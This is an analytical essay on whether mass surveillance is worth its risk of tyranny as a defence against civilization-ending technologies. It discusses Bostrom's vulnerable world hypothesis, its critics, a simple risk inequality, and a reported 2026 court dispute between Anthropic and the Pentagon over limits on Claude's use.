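A company that supplies AI can also try to restrict its use. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Yank-Jacobs (2026), citing The Atlantic, writes that the Pentagon wanted the model to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches.

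The two positions are further apart than they may seem, because American agencies can lawfully buy a good deal of personal data from commercial brokers, and a promise to stay within the law would not rule out using AI to combine it. The Pentagon answered that private companies should not be able to impose such restrictions, as Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports. The Pentagon has a point about legitimacy, since voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, though the public had not voted for this use of the data either.

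In February, the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", meaning a threat to the security of the military's suppliers. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reports. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

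The victory was incomplete. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that a separate case over the Pentagon's restrictions was still pending in Washington, D.C., and that an appeals panel there had declined to suspend them. It also reports that the Pentagon was moving away from Anthropic's products. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, insisted after Lin's ruling that the company was still a designated risk.

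Lin's decision protects a supplier from unlawful retaliation, but it does not forbid the surveillance, and the Pentagon can look for a supplier with fewer objections. Anthropic also might not have been able to enforce its limits once the model was in use. One of its executives testified that Claude ran on an isolated military system where the company had no remote access and no kill switch. Contractual limits like these depend on the customer being honest or an insider being willing to report a breach.

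### Narrow detectors and general models

Narrow detectors are easier to confine than general models, but only if the target is part of the detector. Operators supply the list of targets for a licence-plate reader, as they do for face matching. A DNA screener also compares its input with a list, but the data it receives confines it. DNA orders contain almost nothing about politics, so no list would make the screener find protesters.

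| Data the system receives | Changing the target of a narrow detector | Changing the target of a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for synthetic DNA | Possible, but useful mainly for spying on research | The same |
| Licence plates | Add names or plates to a list | Write an instruction, such as to find regular visitors to a mosque |
| Messages, movements and purchases | Retrain it, or change its list of names or keywords | Write an instruction |

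A general model is hardest to confine in the last row, where its abilities are also most useful for recognising a plot. The safeguards could treat its instructions as part of the approved program, so that changing a sentence would require new signatures from all the keyholders and no single official could redirect it in secret. But the keyholders would find it harder to know what they were approving. They can test a DNA screener on known sequences, whereas the effect of an instruction to flag "preparations for mass violence" depends on how the model interprets the phrase, which might change in a later version.

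Strict approval also conflicts with the main reason for using a general model, which is that the authorities could set it to look for a new weapon within minutes. If the keyholders take a month to change the target, the system may be useless against a newly published method. But a ten-minute process could allow a government to declare an emergency and use the model to search for its opponents before outsiders have time to object.

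## Is the protection worth the risk of tyranny?

A system that watches everyone is probably not worth the risk at present. In most scenarios it would greatly reduce the danger of catastrophe only if it caught nearly every plotter, but a ruler could misuse even one that missed many of them. However, nobody knows how large the danger of catastrophe or tyranny is, and Bostrom makes a serious argument that waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late.

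### Building early

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a dangerous technology to appear and then build the surveillance they need in time. A reliable system would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support, and the warning might last only hours or days. International agreement could take even longer, since one government may drop out just as another is ready to join. Decades of effort during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them and, by his figures, eliminating most of the weapons could have saved over ten trillion dollars. He adds that the warning time could even be negative, if people denied the danger or officials could not explain it without revealing how to cause the harm.

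Public support may also come too late. Bostrom expects that most people would accept a Panopticon after the loss of a few cities, but that without such clear evidence the will to act might never appear. Stopping a germ that could kill billions on its first release would require the system to be in place already, but there would have been no smaller disaster to persuade people to support it.

He suggests that a state could, in theory, build the system in advance and leave most of it unused until an emergency. He admits that this would mean "turnkey totalitarianism", because any later government could switch the system on. He quotes a warning by Sanchez about cameras in people's homes that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and anyone who later came to power could misuse them.

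Standby would also make the system less reliable. Engineers need everyday footage to measure how often the software raises false alarms, and officers need practice. The system would have no record of anything a plotter did before the government switched it on. A state could solve these problems by running the system most of the time, but that would defeat the purpose of keeping it on standby.

Bostrom replies to the fear of tyranny that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in panic. This is possible, but the early project creates a risk of tyranny whether or not a crisis ever comes. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a crisis in the next 50 years would lead to a rushed system, and a 30 per cent chance that a rushed system would end in lasting tyranny. Waiting then carries a 6 per cent risk of tyranny, so the careful system lowers the risk only if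 its own is below 6 per cent, a fifth of the rushed system's. The careful system's risk includes the chance that a frightened government in the same crisis would remove the safeguards and use the cameras already installed.

### A test with numbers

Bostrom says that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting, but he does not say how much. Let $c$ be the yearly probability of catastrophe without the system, $e$ the share of that risk which the system removes, $t$ the yearly probability of lasting tyranny that it adds, and $w$ how bad such a tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. On these two dangers alone, the system does more good than harm if

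$$c\,e > w\,t.$$

As a hypothetical example, assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, that the system halves it, and that tyranny would be as bad as catastrophe. The protection is then worth the risk only if the system adds no more than 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of tyranny. Over a century, that would amount to an added chance of about 5 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on $w$. An event that killed 15 per cent of the population would be enough to count as devastation in Bostrom's definition. Civilization could recover from that, but not from a permanent tyranny. Someone who thought the tyranny ten times as bad as the devastation would accept an added risk of only 0.005 per cent a year. If the weapon would kill everyone, many people would prefer the tyranny, and someone who thought it a tenth as bad as extinction would accept an added risk of 0.5 per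 cent a year. The risks these two people would accept differ by a factor of a hundred, even though they agree on the facts.

Partial detection also changes the answer, because $e$ depends on more than the share of plotters caught. If nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization, catching half the plotters would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, which is Bostrom's estimate for halving the apocalyptic residual. In Sotos's model, attempts are rare and any one of them is enough, so the risk falls almost in proportion to the share caught. The table applies both assumptions to a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, with 8,300 plotters in the first case and the two outcomes counted as equally bad.

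| Share of plotters caught | Most tyranny risk the system may add per year, if the number of attackers needed is unknown | The same, if attempts are rare and one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.008% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 0.026% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 0.051% | 0.099% |
| 99.9% | 0.077% | 0.1% |

Under the first assumption, a system must catch 99 per cent of plotters to halve the risk. If all 8,300 plotters are determined and each has a weapon that can end civilization, even catching 99.9 per cent of them would remove almost none of the risk, so the system would justify almost no added risk of tyranny. Poor detection does not by itself lower $t$, because a system that misses half of all plotters still has a camera on everyone.

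Caplan guessed that the risk of lasting world totalitarianism over a thousand years is 0.1 per cent if the world keeps its separate countries and 25 per cent under a single world government. The difference is about 0.03 per cent a year, which gives a rough idea of how large $t$ might be. By the middle column of the table, a single world system would then pass the test if it caught 99 per cent of plotters and narrowly fail if it caught 90 per cent. But Caplan was guessing about world government in general, and universal surveillance would presumably increase the danger.

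The risk of catastrophe is no easier to estimate. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Bostrom's paper, calculated how high the risk per invention could have been with humanity still more likely than not to survive until now. Even at the lowest of these limits, a future society that made three billion inventions a year would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving each year. That figure is a lower bound on the chance of survival, not a forecast, so it is compatible with almost any value of $c$.

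Experts who take both dangers seriously do not supply the missing numbers either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who would bet against biological attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. But across millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious danger of a major attack, possibly with millions of casualties. An attack that killed a few million people would still be far below the 1.2 billion deaths in Bostrom's definition. Amodei also writes in the essay that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he counts AI-powered mass surveillance among the tools autocracies could use for oppression, and wants democracies to avoid any use of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

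The inequality also omits the possibility of waiting for a warning, which weakens the case for building early. If 60 per cent of dangerous discoveries would give enough warning to build a system in time, an early system deserves credit only for the other 40 per cent. The most it could add to the yearly risk of tyranny and still be worth building would then fall from 0.05 to 0.02 per cent, though this limit would be somewhat higher if the early system pre-empted a worse one.

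The other omission is the harm surveillance can do even if it stays in good hands. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, begins with the best case, in which well-meaning people run an effective, global system that the public has approved. Even then, she argues, people who know they are watched would think less freely and behave more conventionally. Bostrom mentions the same danger, though he also expects less crime and more trust between strangers. Brewer then drops the favourable assumptions one at a time. If people wrongly believed the system was effective, they would be less inclined to prepare for its failure, and a malicious person with no other way to do great harm would have a reason to seek a job inside it. She tentatively concludes that universal surveillance is probably a bad idea.

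### Could repression create more attackers?

The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could increase the number of plotters, which we have so far treated as fixed. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later receives a message from another planet, she invites its inhabitants to invade.

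Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Surveillance introduced to stop these people could gradually make a society more totalitarian, which would produce more of them and seem to justify still more surveillance.

The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration is a novel, and he does not estimate how large the effect would be. Free societies also produce plotters. Even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism, and Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. A system that catches half of all plotters does no good if it also doubles their number, while one that catches 99 per cent would have to multiply their number by a hundred to be useless. The Ye Wenjie effect is therefore a much stronger objection to mediocre surveillance than to nearly perfect surveillance,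 but only the mediocre kind is likely to exist soon.

Ćirković recommends opposing totalitarian movements and trying to deradicalize people who might want to destroy civilization. He suspects deradicalization will be easier with people embittered by repression, since their opposition to it may reflect sound moral instincts. Bostrom's calculation about halving the residual also applies here. Ćirković accepts that the residual will not reach zero but argues that shrinking it would still gain time. This approach would give nobody a new instrument of control, so it could pass the test even if its benefit were small.

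### The state as the greater danger

Tabarrok goes further and argues that a world surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe, making it a mistake even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered. Some of the deadliest events in history were states killing or starving people within their own borders. To prevent catastrophe for centuries, a state would have to stay in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures and suppress inventions that might create rivals. It would also want a technological lead over its subjects, and might develop the weapons it had forbidden everyone else to study. If 15 per cent of the world's people resisted and the state killed them, it would have caused devastation by Bostrom's own definition.

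He adds that governments often fail to solve problems well within their power. Many subsidize farming and fossil fuels in ways that do widespread harm, because small groups benefit and lobby for the money. A world state might do worse, since it could spread the cost of each favour over billions of people.

One reply is that strong surveillance might be needed only for a dangerous period, and only for certain activities. Tabarrok answers that this requires a reliable way to take the powers back, and that Bostrom does not supply one. I think Tabarrok is right about this, but his historical argument is weaker. None of the massacres he has in mind reached 15 per cent of the world's population, and they happened when only states could kill on such a scale. A Type-1 technology would let others do so too, so we cannot judge from the past whether they or states would then be the greater danger. His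 argument does establish that $e$ could be negative, in which case the system would fail the test even without considering tyranny.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to how such comparisons are framed. They argue that treating "humanity" as the single thing to protect hides large differences in who creates the dangers and who is exposed to them, and could let a global security elite present its own interests as everyone's. Somebody also has to choose the value of $w$ in the test, and a Uyghur who has been in a camp would probably choose differently from an official who runs one.

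They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is a condition that makes future harm possible. Emergency powers adopted against a threat can end when the threat does, but a risk may never go away. This is a problem for a system on standby, because the next invention could always be the black ball, so no event would prove the system unnecessary. A law could make the powers expire unless legislators renewed them, but they would face the same uncertainty at every vote.

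Ćirković defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry, saying Bostrom's measures would raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper, but governments would judge the size of the threat, perhaps from information they could not publish. Hobson and Corry's criticism can guide policy only so far, though, because they do not say what a government should do if a Type-1 technology appears.

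### Collapse without an attacker

Surveillance may also be aimed at the wrong danger. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, suggests that continued technological development could make civilization so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain, even if nobody intends any harm. If a system needs all of its $N$ parts, and part $i$ has an independent probability $F_i$ of failing, the probability that the system fails is

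$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i).$$

With 100 parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, that comes to 63 per cent.

Shared suppliers can make matters worse. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Manheim argues that companies spend too little on preventing such failures because much of the cost falls on others. He says his hypothesis fails if any of several assumptions is false, including that critical systems keep becoming more efficient at the expense of resilience. That assumption may not always hold, since engineers have deliberately made computer networks resilient.

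Preventive policing does nothing about this kind of collapse, so Manheim wants more investment in resilient technology. He considers his hypothesis compatible with Bostrom's, since both dangers may be real. But his hypothesis gives another reason to worry about a Panopticon. If civilization depended on one network of cameras, data centres and software to survive, a long power cut or a faulty update could leave it unprotected.

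### Defences that need little surveillance

Some defences work whoever the attacker is. Bostrom recommends promoting outbreak monitoring, public health and better air filters, though he warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. Tabarrok adds cheap vaccines and protective equipment. These measures would also help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so they would be useful even if nobody would destroy civilization given the means.

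| Measure | How it would help | What it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | Gives health services an early start on isolation and treatment | A germ that spreads widely before people fall ill |
| Air filtration | Removes airborne germs indoors | Infection outdoors, or through food, water or insects |
| Vaccines | Make people immune | A new germ that spreads faster than factories can make doses |
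| Map of dangerous technologies | Helps funders and governments avoid certain research | An attack by any method that somebody has already discovered |

None of them would stop "easy nukes". Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear explosions. Tabarrok suggests blast-resistant buildings and living further apart, which might save many lives but would mean abandoning cities as we know them.

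Defenders of Bostrom object that a black-ball germ devastates civilization by default, so filters and vaccines must already have failed against it. This is true by definition, but whether a germ is a black ball depends on which defences exist when it appears, and good enough defences could turn a black ball gray. They would also weaken the case for surveillance. If they cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent, a surveillance system that halved the remaining risk could add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of tyranny without raising the total risk. Controls on choke points would reduce the remaining risk of catastrophe further.

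Tabarrok goes further and concludes that faster progress is safer because it brings antidotes sooner. But antidotes also have to be deployed. An attacker may need to release a germ only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so the attacker would have a long head start even if both were invented on the same day.

Ćirković's map is meant to work earlier than these defences, by showing which inventions would be black balls so that people can avoid developing them. He compares it to the "tech tree" in strategy games, which shows the inventions that lead to each new one. Researchers would build the map from patent records, surveys of experts and computer simulations, and use it to judge which lines of research are dangerous. He concedes that critics may consider the task too complex, but replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte, for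 instance, argued that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Ćirković admits that such examples do not prove the map can be made.

A rough map seems feasible for fields that scientists already understand, such as the study of known pathogens, and it could help governments decide which research to slow down. It is much less likely to reveal a surprise like "easy nukes". In 1933, nobody could have mapped that danger without doing the physics that would have led them to discover the weapon. Attackers could also use a detailed map, so its makers would face Szilard's dilemma over secrecy.
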